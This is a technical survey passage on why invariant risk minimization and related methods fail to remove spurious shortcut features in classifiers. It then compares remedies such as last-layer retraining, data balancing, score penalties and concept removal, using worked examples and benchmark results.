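In the model, the label Y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The input is a mixture of two groups of features:

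W ~ N(Yμ, σ²)

A ~ N(Yμₑ, σₑ²)

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v in each dimension. W contains the features the classifier should use, and its distribution within each class is the same in every environment. A contains d shortcut dimensions, whose means and variance depend on the environment e. The mixing loses no information, so a network could in principle recover both W and A. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each of E environments, so sampling error can't explain the failures.

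Suppose the mixing and the representation are both linear. If E is greater than d, every useful representation that satisfies the constraint does not depend on A, apart from special cases such as an environment whose shortcut means are a weighted average of the others'. IRM then finds the best predictor based on W alone. If E is d or less, some combination of shortcuts generally satisfies the constraint too. Adding this combination to W lowers the training loss, so IRM's solution depends on shortcuts. The threshold is d because, roughly, a combination of d shortcuts has d adjustable weights and each environment imposes one condition on them.

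### Two shortcuts whose sum looks invariant

In one example, the labels are balanced and there are two shortcut dimensions, A₁ and A₂. If a feature has class means ±m and variance v, the log-odds of Y = +1 rise by 2m/v for each unit of the feature. The feature satisfies IRM's constraint if this coefficient is the same in every environment.

| Environment | Class means of (A₁, A₂) | Variance of each | Class means of A₁ + A₂ | Variance of the sum | Log-odds coefficient |
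|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | ±(1, 0) | 1 | ±1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second training | ±(0, 2) | 2 | ±2 | 4 | 1 |
| New | ±(−1, −1) | 1 | ±(−2) | 2 | −2 |

Neither shortcut appears invariant on its own, because A₁ has a coefficient of 2 in the first training environment and 0 in the second, while A₂ has 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Their sum has a coefficient of 1 in both, so it appears invariant. A classifier that predicts the sign of the sum is right 76% of the time in the first environment and 84% in the second. In the new environment, where the coefficient is −2, it is right only 8% of the time.

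If we add a single wanted feature W with class means ±0.5 and variance 1, W alone gives 69% accuracy in every environment. The predictor W + A₁ + A₂ also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower loss than W alone and reaches 81% and 87% accuracy in the training environments, but only 19% in the new environment. Including the new environment in the training data would reveal the problem, because no weighted sum of A₁ and A₂ has the same coefficient in all three environments.

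### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues showed how many environments are sufficient for invariant training on linear problems. Even in the most favourable case, their condition requires more than d + d/c environments, where d is the number of unwanted dimensions and c the number of wanted ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues lowered the requirement to more than d for their model and proved that d or fewer are not enough. This is still hard to meet for images, where a background may affect hundreds of dimensions and a study may have only two or three environments.

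They checked the threshold in a simulation with three wanted dimensions and six shortcut dimensions. The wanted features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the shortcuts allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when the shortcuts reversed. With more than six, IRM did much better under the reversal and came close to the best invariant predictor. At exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution. Even then, success depended on choosing λ and the learning rate well, because training otherwise often collapsed to the ERM solution.

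The shortcuts can also replace the wanted features entirely. In the worked example, A₁ + A₂ is more accurate than W in both training environments, so a predictor that ignores W satisfies the constraint and makes fewer errors. In simulations with a shortcut variance of 1, such predictors outperformed the wanted features until there were about d − c environments. With 100 shortcut dimensions and 10 wanted ones, that would be about 90 environments.

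### Networks that are invariant only near the training data

With non-linear mixing, even a number of environments greater than d gives no such guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a representation that behaves differently in two regions:

1. Draw a ball around the shortcut means of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples.
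2. Inside the balls, output W and replace A with zeros.
3. Outside the balls, output both W and A.
4. Use the final layer that ERM would learn from W and A.

The predictions match those of the best invariant predictor inside the balls and those of ERM outside them. If the variance is 1 and each ball has a radius of √(1.5d), where d is the number of shortcut dimensions, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most exp(−d/32). This bound is 4.4% for 100 dimensions and less than one in a trillion for 1,000. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks roughly with the square of this share, so it is practically zero in high dimensions.

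If a new environment's shortcut means are far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the network behaves like ERM. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough, the network's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that training environments diverse enough to prevent this would also allow ERM to do well.

The construction proves that IRM's objective permits such a network, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise them. In Coloured MNIST, both colours appear in every environment, so there is no separate region of colours where a network could behave differently.

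### The gap between IRM and its linear form

IRMv1 approximates a linear form of IRM, in which the final layer can only combine the numbers in the representation linearly. In the full version, the final layer can be any function. In the two-bit model of Coloured MNIST described earlier, both versions found the right predictor when the shape X₁ disagreed with the label 25% of the time. Kamath and colleagues found that their results differ when X₁ disagrees with the label only 10% of the time and the colour X₂ disagrees with it 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. In the test environment, X₂ disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

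The table gives the predictions for X₁ = +1. Flipping both features flips the sign of the prediction. The loss is again half the squared error.

| Method | Prediction, X₂ = +1 | Prediction, X₂ = −1 | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
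| Linear form of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form depends on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. X₁ determines the sign of all three predictors' outputs, so each is 90% accurate in every environment. The harm is to their predicted probabilities, which matters if a decision depends on them.

Full IRM requires examples with the same prediction to have the same average label in every environment. The linear form requires only that rescaling all the predictions would not reduce the loss. For a predictor f, that means

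average of f(X) · (f(X) − Y) = 0

This is a single condition for each environment, so errors on different examples can cancel. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when both features are +1, slightly below the prediction of 0.956. When X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, the average label is 0.385, above the prediction of 0.294. The overestimate in the first case exactly offsets the underestimate in the second. In the test environment, the average labels are 0 and 0.976, so both predictions are badly wrong, but their errors still cancel and the gradient penalty would be zero.

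Adding environments that differ only in the strength of the colour can't rule out this predictor, because the condition is linear in the rate at which X₂ disagrees with the label. A predictor that satisfies it at two rates therefore satisfies it at every rate. The linear form selects the same predictor for any set of training environments in which X₂ disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time. Increasing λ makes the result worse, because it moves IRMv1's solution from ERM's predictor towards the linear form's. In this family of problems, the extra solutions exist only when X₁ disagrees with the label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time, so the problem doesn't occur in the usual version of Coloured MNIST, which has 25% label noise.

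Neural networks only partly reproduced this result. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method, with random settings, on a version of the failing case built from digit images. IRMv1 lost the advantage over ERM that it had on ordinary Coloured MNIST, but its test loss was about equal to ERM's, not higher. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed colour and shape separately, a design closer to the two-bit model.

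### Choosing the wrong invariant feature

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor when more than one feature is invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature's value, but no predictor that uses both features is invariant. The first feature is non-zero in two thirds of examples in every environment. The second is non-zero more often than that in the training environments, so it gives a lower training loss and IRM selects it. In other environments where the second feature is almost always zero, the loss of the predictor based on it approaches 0.50, the same as always predicting zero. A predictor based on the first feature would have kept the loss at 0.47.

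A laboratory test could cause this problem if its result meant the same thing at every hospital but many hospitals rarely ordered it. Requiring the joint distribution of representation and label to match across environments would prevent the problem. But Kamath and colleagues consider this requirement too strict, since it cannot be met when class frequencies differ between environments.

### Small errors in the estimated correlations

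Real environments contain a limited number of examples, so even a truly invariant feature will correlate slightly differently with the label in each environment. If the constraint were enforced exactly, it would usually exclude every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues illustrated this with three environments in which X₁ disagreed with the label 25% of the time and X₂ disagreed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Both forms of IRM found the right predictor. When the researchers changed the rates for X₁ to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for X₂, the linear form predicted zero for every input.

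Errors of half a percentage point in the rate for X₁ are typical with about 7,500 examples per environment. IRMv1 tolerates such errors better because its penalty allows small violations. When the penalty weight λ was small, its solution hardly changed, but above a threshold it switched abruptly to predicting zero. The weight must therefore be large enough to discourage use of the shortcut and small enough to tolerate sampling error. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing it with the amount of data, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

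### When the environment predicts the label

IRM compares average labels only for representations that occur in more than one environment. A network can avoid the comparison by encoding which environment an example came from. Suppose 90% of patients at hospital A are sick and 10% at hospital B, and each hospital puts its own token on every scan. A representation containing only the token satisfies the constraint, because neither token appears at the other hospital. It predicts the diagnosis correctly 90% of the time, and its IRMv1 penalty is zero if the predicted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

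*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with coloured digits. One training environment had 90% positive examples and the other 10%. Positive digits were usually green in the first and blue in the second, while negative digits were usually red in both. Colour therefore gave information about both the environment and the label. In the test environment, the classes were balanced and most positive digits were red. As in Coloured MNIST, a random 25% of labels were wrong.

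Balancing the classes within each environment did not help. It removes the link between environment and label, but a representation can still encode both the environment and the colour. Guo and colleagues instead added a penalty that makes the distribution of representations within each label similar across environments. The table shows test accuracy for different shares of training digits with the usual colour for their class and environment. The matching method trains a second network to guess the environment from the representation and label, and trains the main network to make those guesses wrong.

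| Training method | 80% usual colour | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Matching without IRM | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination improved on IRM at 80% and 85% but not at 90%, where both were close to chance. Matching alone did about as badly as ERM, so the IRM penalty was still necessary.

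Matching would also reject the sum of shortcuts in the worked example, because its class means and variances differ between the training environments. But 2A₁ + A₂ would pass if both environments had a variance of 1, because it would then have class means of ±2 and a variance of 5 in both. The method can also remove useful features if their distribution within a class differs between environments, for example because one hospital treats more severe cases of the same disease.

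### Networks that memorise the training data

IRMv1's penalty is also weak when a network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that if the training losses add up to at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the gradient changes with the multiplier w. A low loss can therefore make the penalty small whatever features the network uses.

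Suppose a network memorises the Coloured MNIST training set, including the flipped labels, and gives every recorded label a probability of 0.999. Its average loss is 0.001. Each logit is about 6.9 in absolute value, so the gradient is about 0.001 × 6.9 = 0.007 and the penalty, which is the gradient squared, is 0.00005. With λ = 100, the loss and weighted penalty add up to about 0.006 per environment. The invariant predictor has no penalty, but its loss is 0.56 because it is right only 75% of the time. A larger λ does not help, since the penalty keeps falling as the network becomes more confident.

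Yoshida and Slavakis observed a milder form of this on Coloured MNIST with ResNet-18, a standard image network. IRMv1's penalty approached zero in the last 50 passes through the data, but it did worse in testing than two modified versions whose penalties stayed higher. They also cite work from 2022 in which over-parameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the training data, had zero penalty and still depended on shortcuts. One proposed remedy is to prune the network, which limits its ability to memorise. The bound is weak when the training loss is high, as it is with noisy labels that the network hasn't memorised.

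### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring the gradient for each example before averaging, instead of squaring the average gradient. The new penalty is then an ordinary average over examples, so it can be calculated for hypothetical mixtures of the training environments. Some of these mixtures exaggerate the differences between the real environments by giving one a negative weight. One version of the method penalises the worst mixture, and the other adds the variance of the penalty across environments.

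In a regression problem with known causes, the worst-case version reduced the error in the weights on those causes by 72% compared with IRMv1, but by only 29% when the two training environments were more alike. On images, the variance version worked better. It raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1% on Coloured MNIST, but by no more than half a point on three other datasets. On one of these, PACS, ERM had a higher average accuracy than IRMv1 and both modified versions. The larger gain on Coloured MNIST is consistent with the theory, but the results give little reason to expect much improvement on more realistic images.

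The repair also leaves the memorisation problem unsolved. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero for each one, so the new penalty is close to zero for every mixture of environments. When the labels are noisy, the penalty also penalises the correct predictor, which is f = 0.5X₁ in the original two-bit problem. The gradient is −0.25 when X₁ agrees with the label, which happens 75% of the time, and 0.75 when it does not. The average gradient is zero, but the average squared gradient is 0.19, so a very large λ would push the predictions towards zero.

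### Limiting the information in the representation

Another way to exclude shortcuts is to penalise a representation for carrying too much information about the input. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, maximise

I(Φ(X); Y) − λ I(Y; e | Φ(X)) − β I(X; Φ(X))

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts the label. The second penalises any extra information that the environment gives about the label once the representation is known. To estimate it, the method compares the shared predictor with one that also receives the environment label. The third term is the bottleneck, which favours a representation that keeps as little of the input as possible.

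The second term addresses the gap between full IRM and its linear form, because the predictors can be nonlinear. In the failing two-bit case, examples with a prediction of 0.956 have an average label of 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so this term would be positive.

The bottleneck targets combinations of shortcuts that pass as invariant. It also targets reliance on a shortcut when the wanted features are enough to classify every example. This can happen because training tends to favour classifiers with small weights. Classifying every example with the wanted features alone may require large weights, whereas a classifier that uses the shortcut for most examples needs only small weights on the wanted features to correct the rest. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier restricted to one feature would have to use the wanted one, because the unstable shortcut violates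 the constraint and the other features predict the label less well.

That last assumption can fail. In the worked example, A₁ + A₂ satisfies the constraint and predicts the label better than W in both training environments, so a classifier restricted to one feature would use the shortcut. The bottleneck is also unlikely to exclude a hospital token, because distinguishing two hospitals takes only one bit of information.

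In an experiment with coloured digits designed to expose IRM's failures, test accuracy was 11.2% for ERM and 58.0% for IRM. Li and colleagues' method, which uses a bottleneck and a new invariance term, reached 74.2%, compared with 66.9% without the bottleneck and 69.5% without the invariance term. Both parts seem to help, although the full method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Ordinary IRM with a bottleneck reached 71.8%, so the new invariance term was not needed for much of the improvement.

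### Penalising differences in loss

Risk extrapolation, or REx, penalises the variance of the loss across environments:

minimise over f: average of Rᵉ(f) + λ · variance of Rᵉ(f)

A large enough λ fixes the failing two-bit case. ERM and the linear form each have different losses in the two training environments, while full IRM's predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both, the lowest possible for a predictor with equal losses. In this model, the loss changes linearly with the rate at which X₂ disagrees with the label, so a predictor with equal losses at two rates has the same loss at every rate, including 50%, where X₂ is useless and the lowest possible loss is 0.18.

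However, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that shortcuts can also satisfy this requirement. In the worked example, A₁ + A₂ would incur a penalty because its accuracy is 76% in one training environment and 84% in the other. But √2·A₁ + A₂ is 79% accurate in both, so its error rate has zero variance, yet it is only 8% accurate in the new environment. The non-linear construction also largely avoids the penalty, because its predictions differ from the invariant predictor's on so few training examples that its error rate can hardly vary.

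The hospital token passes as well, since it predicts the diagnosis with 90% accuracy at both hospitals. A network that memorises all its training examples also passes, because its loss is near zero in every environment. REx can also penalise the correct predictor. If the label is noisier in one environment than in another, as in the numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, even a predictor that uses the true causal relationship has unequal losses.

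### Conditions under which IRM is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM can minimise the worst-case loss without assuming a linear or normal model. They divide the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and consider every environment in which P(Y | X₁) is the same. X₂ may have any relationship with the label. IRM's solution then has the lowest possible worst-case loss across all these environments if four main conditions hold:

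- Every continuous representation that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all the others.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- The relationship between X₁ and the label is continuous in regression. In classification, more than one label must be possible for each value of X₁.

An analyst can satisfy the third condition by choosing a large enough representation. The first condition is much harder to satisfy. It fails in the examples with the sum of shortcuts and the hospital token, which are invariant only in the training environments. An analyst cannot confirm it from the training data, because it concerns environments that nobody has observed. Toyota and Fukumizu say that finding sufficient conditions for it in their general setting is an open problem.

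The second condition matters even if the first holds. If no training hospital treated children, the training loss would not constrain predictions for features that only children have. The proof also assumes that training solves the full IRM problem with unlimited data. It therefore does not cover IRMv1, or rule out failures caused by memorisation or by the gap between full IRM and its linear form.

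## Deciding whether to change the representation or only the final layer

An analyst can address a shortcut by changing the representation or only the final layer. Invariance penalties and feature recombination usually involve retraining the whole network. Refitting only the final layer takes much less compute, and the result helps to show whether the representation already contains the information needed for classification.

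### Refitting the final layer on balanced data

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary test images and on the same kind of birds against plain grey. When 95% of the training birds matched their background, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey ones. When every training bird matched its background, accuracy was 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on grey images. The other networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as this one, but their final layers gave the background too much weight.

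Their remedy is deep feature reweighting, the DFR method from the earlier comparison with generated backgrounds.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data. This step needs no shortcut labels.
2. Take held-out examples with shortcut labels and discard some at random until every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.
3. Compute the representations of these examples and fit a new final layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
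4. Repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The table compares DFR with ERM and with GroupDRO, which needs shortcut labels for the whole training set. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
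| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut helps, so some loss is to be expected.

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer with about 500 images, although each representation has 2,048 numbers. Without the penalty on the weights, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%. Compared with refitting only the final layer with the penalty, retraining more of the network on the same images lowered accuracy, to 90.7% when they retrained the last block of layers and to 35.6% when they retrained every layer from scratch.

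The final layer should be trained on examples that the rest of the network has not trained on. When DFR used a balanced subset of the original training data, its accuracy was only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network has already fitted the rare examples in that subset, so their representations differ from those of new examples of the same kind. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rare groups out of the first stage and used them only to train the final layer, accuracy rose to 89.0% and 66.5%. If counterexamples are scarce, it may be better to save them for the final layer.

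### What the gains come from

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to test whether GroupDRO learns a better representation than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO. After both final layers were refitted, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for GroupDRO. Across six datasets, no specialised training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ERM after refitting. GroupDRO's benefit therefore came mostly from a better final layer.

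The choice of network mattered more. A ConvNeXt network pretrained on a larger image collection reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ordinary training and refitting. But pretraining can account for nearly all of the Waterbirds score, since this network reached 94% when only its final layer was trained on the bird images. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether a method improves representations.

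Refitting the final layer helps less on some other datasets. On chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a drain inserted to treat the disease, it seldom helped, apparently because the layer already weighted the features well. On satellite images, the best refitted network was only 50.6% accurate in its worst region.

The comparison should also include balancing the data before training the whole network. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) either discarded examples until all groups were as small as the smallest or sampled the rare groups more often. Both approaches have the same purpose as reweighting by a recorded confounder. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

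| Dataset | Examples kept after discarding | ERM | Rare groups sampled more often | Examples discarded | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 224 of 4,795 | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 5,548 of 162,770 | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MNLI | 9,126 of 206,175 | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 50,924 of 269,038 | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Balancing performed about as well as GroupDRO except on MNLI, where it did worse. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words appear in too few MNLI sentences to dominate training, so discarding most of the data hurts more than it helps. Discarding examples to equalise only the class sizes did worse than ERM on average, probably because it can remove many of the already scarce counterexamples to the shortcut.

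ERM scored 79.7% on CelebA here, against 46.9% in the DFR experiments. The studies differ in more than tuning, but better settings may achieve much of DFR's apparent 41-point gain. Choosing those settings also requires shortcut labels. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 10.4 points for the discarding method.

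Later work has narrowed the claim that refitting the final layer is enough. Earlier experiments had found that refitting helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) instead found no improvement over ERM when the two sets had the same group proportions, and a large improvement when the held-out groups were better balanced. Their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis that refitting helps because training clusters the representations of each class tightly for training examples but not for unseen ones. Automatic feature reweighting, which seems to work without group labels, gives more weight to held-out examples that the ERM network classifies poorly. Those examples tend to come from the rare groups, so the method balances the groups indirectly.

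*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) selects training data without group labels. The method trains one network to learn the shortcut and a second to learn what the first missed, then uses both networks' losses to judge how hard each part of an example is. Ordinary training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The paper's theory also suggests why balance matters. If a share α of the examples match the shortcut, a simplified network learns the shortcut first whenever the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the wanted feature. At α = 0.95, this happens once the shortcut is about 11% stronger than the wanted feature, but at α = 0.5 it never happens because 2α − 1 is zero.

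### Why a network uses a shortcut it does not need

The ground in a picture of a cow can help a model recognize the animal when it is small or blurred. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where the shortcut adds no information about the label. One input equals the label, +1 or −1, in every example. A second input, the shortcut, is +10 or −10 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Another 298 inputs are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, classified all the training examples correctly. On data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%. The training loss was about one billionth, so stopping training too early does not explain the errors.

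This happens because, when several linear classifiers fit the training data perfectly, gradient training with cross-entropy moves the model towards the *max-margin* solution. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label.

An invented example shows why this favours the shortcut. Each of 100 images has a stable feature equal to its label and a shortcut of +10 or −10 that agrees with the label in 95 images. Each image also has its own quirk, an input that is 10 for that image and 0 for all the others.

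- A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1.
- A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the 95 matching images a score of 1 in the right direction. The other five are wrong by the same amount, and a weight of size 0.2 on each of their quirks corrects them. The sum of squares is 0.01 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.21.
- The max-margin solution mixes the two. The shortcut contributes 0.74 to the score and the stable feature 0.17, with the quirks making up the difference.

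The model has learned no weight for a new image's quirk, so whenever the shortcut and the stable feature disagree, it follows the shortcut and gets the prediction wrong.

If the training set had five images of each kind instead, the shortcut would get no weight, because a positive and a negative weight would be equally useful. Counting the five exceptions more heavily would not change the max-margin solution, because it depends only on which examples must have a score of at least 1. This helps to explain why discarding examples can work better than weighting them when a network fits all its training data. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, weighting examples depended on early stopping or strong penalties on the network's weights, while discarding them hardly did. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to equalise the groups can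 also reduce a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the noise has heavy tails.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when few examples contradict the shortcut, the shortcut is large and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even with fewer weights than training examples. A confounder can explain why grass and cows occur together, but not why a network uses the grass when the cow is plainly visible. In such tasks, changing the loss may help even without information about the confounder.

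The correlation still matters, as the balanced version of the example shows. Many tasks, such as Coloured MNIST with its noisy labels, have no stable feature that predicts the label perfectly. In these tasks the shortcut improves prediction on the training distribution, and the usual explanation applies.

Puli and colleagues propose discouraging large differences between scores. One version adds λf(x)² to the loss, where f(x) is the score. Without using shortcut labels for training or for choosing the settings, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 70.3% on CelebA, from 69.1% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 60.7% to 67.8% on CivilComments. They proved that equal scores rule out the shortcut in their linear problem if there are more examples than inputs. The example with quirks has more inputs than images, and its max-margin solution already gives every image a score of exactly 1, so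 equal scores would not help. The proof also doesn't cover large networks, so the evidence for them comes from these experiments.

### Why erasing a shortcut can erase the wanted features

Another option is to remove the shortcut from the representation. Methods for this usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the unwanted concept from the representation. Null-space projection removes the direction that the probe uses, then trains a new probe and repeats. Adversarial removal trains the representation so that the probe fails.

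*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe for a concept may use features we want to keep, even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. In the paper's illustration, the representation has one number for profession, p, and one for gender, g. The values below are invented.

1. In one profession p is 3, and in the other it is −3. For most men g is 9, and for most women it is −9. The exceptions are some men in the first profession with g = 4 and some women in the second with g = −4.
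2. A probe that uses only g classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest people are at a distance of 4 from its boundary. A probe with the score 0.6p + 0.8g is also always right, but the nearest people are at a distance of 5. Max-margin training therefore chooses the second probe, although it is no more accurate.
3. Projection subtracts the probe's score times (0.6, 0.8) from each representation. The number for profession becomes 0.64p − 0.48g.
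4. For a man in the first profession with g = 9, this is −2.4. For a woman in the same profession with g = −9, it is 6.24. A classifier that read the sign of p was right about both before the projection, and now assigns the man to the wrong profession. Removing gender has made it depend on gender.
5. All the representations now lie on one line. A second projection along that line would reduce them all to zero.

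Kumar and colleagues then applied null-space projection to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, which a good removal method should leave unchanged. On MNLI, with negation as the concept, accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever concept and label were correlated. Stopping the projection early did not solve the problem. On artificial text where concept and label agreed 80% of the time, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than it had before any removal.

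Adversarial removal reduced the dependence on negation in MNLI but left much of it in place. On two Twitter datasets, it did not significantly change the dependence on gender or race.

The probe's accuracy is also a poor measure of success. If concept and label agree in 80% of examples, a probe can predict the concept 80% of the time from a representation that contains only the wanted features, and may reach the same accuracy when the representation also contains the concept. Testing the probe separately within each class avoids the ambiguity. Kumar and colleagues also propose comparing a classifier's accuracy on the counterexamples with that of a classifier trained on data where the concept never varies. If the two accuracies are 60% and 80%, the spuriousness score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

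### When removal can help at all

Fair representation learning trains a representation to be independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked when this could improve accuracy, assuming it removed the attribute perfectly. They call the method *effective* if it removes information about the attribute that ERM would have encoded, and *harmless* if it loses nothing that helps predict the label in use.

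The argument assumes that ERM encodes only information that helps predict the label. Removing the attribute's features is then effective only if they improve prediction in the training data beyond what the disease features provide, and harmless only if they don't do so in the data where the model is used. Both conditions can't hold when the two datasets have the same distribution, so a random test split is unsuitable for measuring the benefit of removal.

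The simulation by Puli and colleagues violates this assumption, because the model relied on a shortcut that added no information. The model was about 90% accurate where the shortcut matched the label and 30% accurate where it did not, which gives about 84% on data like the training data. A rule based on the stable feature would always be right. With limited data, removing the shortcut could therefore help even without a shift.

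The medical experiments show little such benefit. Jones and colleagues trained 660 networks on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. When training and test data came from the same source, adversarial removal either made no clear difference or lowered accuracy. They then biased the training data against one group by dropping examples, altering images or altering labels, and tested on unbiased data. Removal helped that group only when they had altered the images and the attribute was easy to recognise. When the attribute was hard to recognise, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the same features carried information about both the attribute and the disease.

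A representation that looks fair on one task may not be fair on another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) reports that supposedly fair representations could produce larger gaps between groups than the unfair baseline when the task was weakly related to the training label.

### What to try first

The first step is to label the shortcut in a held-out set and use part of that set to choose the ERM settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. The next is to refit the final layer on a balanced part of the set and compare the result with training the whole network on balanced data. The table shows how many examples the experiments had of the rarest combination of label and shortcut. These counts reflect what was in the datasets and are not minimum requirements.

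| Option | Shortcut labels needed | Examples of the rarest combination |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise large scores | None, though labels help to choose settings | No set number |
| Refit the final layer | Held-out data | About 125 on Waterbirds, 613 on MNLI |
| Train on balanced data | Training and validation data | 56 on Waterbirds, 1,387 on CelebA, 1,521 on MNLI, 12,731 on CivilComments |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation data | The same as for balanced training |

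Half of a balanced Waterbirds set consists of counterexamples, so refitting used about 250 counterexamples and balanced training used 112. Balanced training could use so few only because the network was already pretrained.

Like balancing, refitting corrects only for labelled shortcuts and can do harm in causal tasks with a common cause. In those tasks, the overall independence penalty on the original data is the better choice.

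Comparing the refitted classifier with a network trained on data without the shortcut, such as birds on a plain grey background, helps show whether the representation must change. If the refitted classifier is much worse, the next step is to refit it on a larger balanced set. If its accuracy rises, the final layer had too little data. If its accuracy stays low, the representation probably lacks the wanted feature or does not encode it in a form that a linear layer can use.

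Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case when they trained on Waterbirds without pretraining. Refitting the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, because the training set's fewer than 5,000 images were too few to learn what the birds look like. On digits with five classes and five colours, a network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%. Refitting gave 91.6% when 95% of the training digits had the colour of their class, 80.4% at 99.5% and 77.3% at 100%. When the correlation is almost perfect, a few counterexamples in the first stage of training can therefore matter too. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer network can learn the shortcut quickly while the wanted feature barely changes from its random starting point, which would leave little of that feature for a new final layer to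 use.

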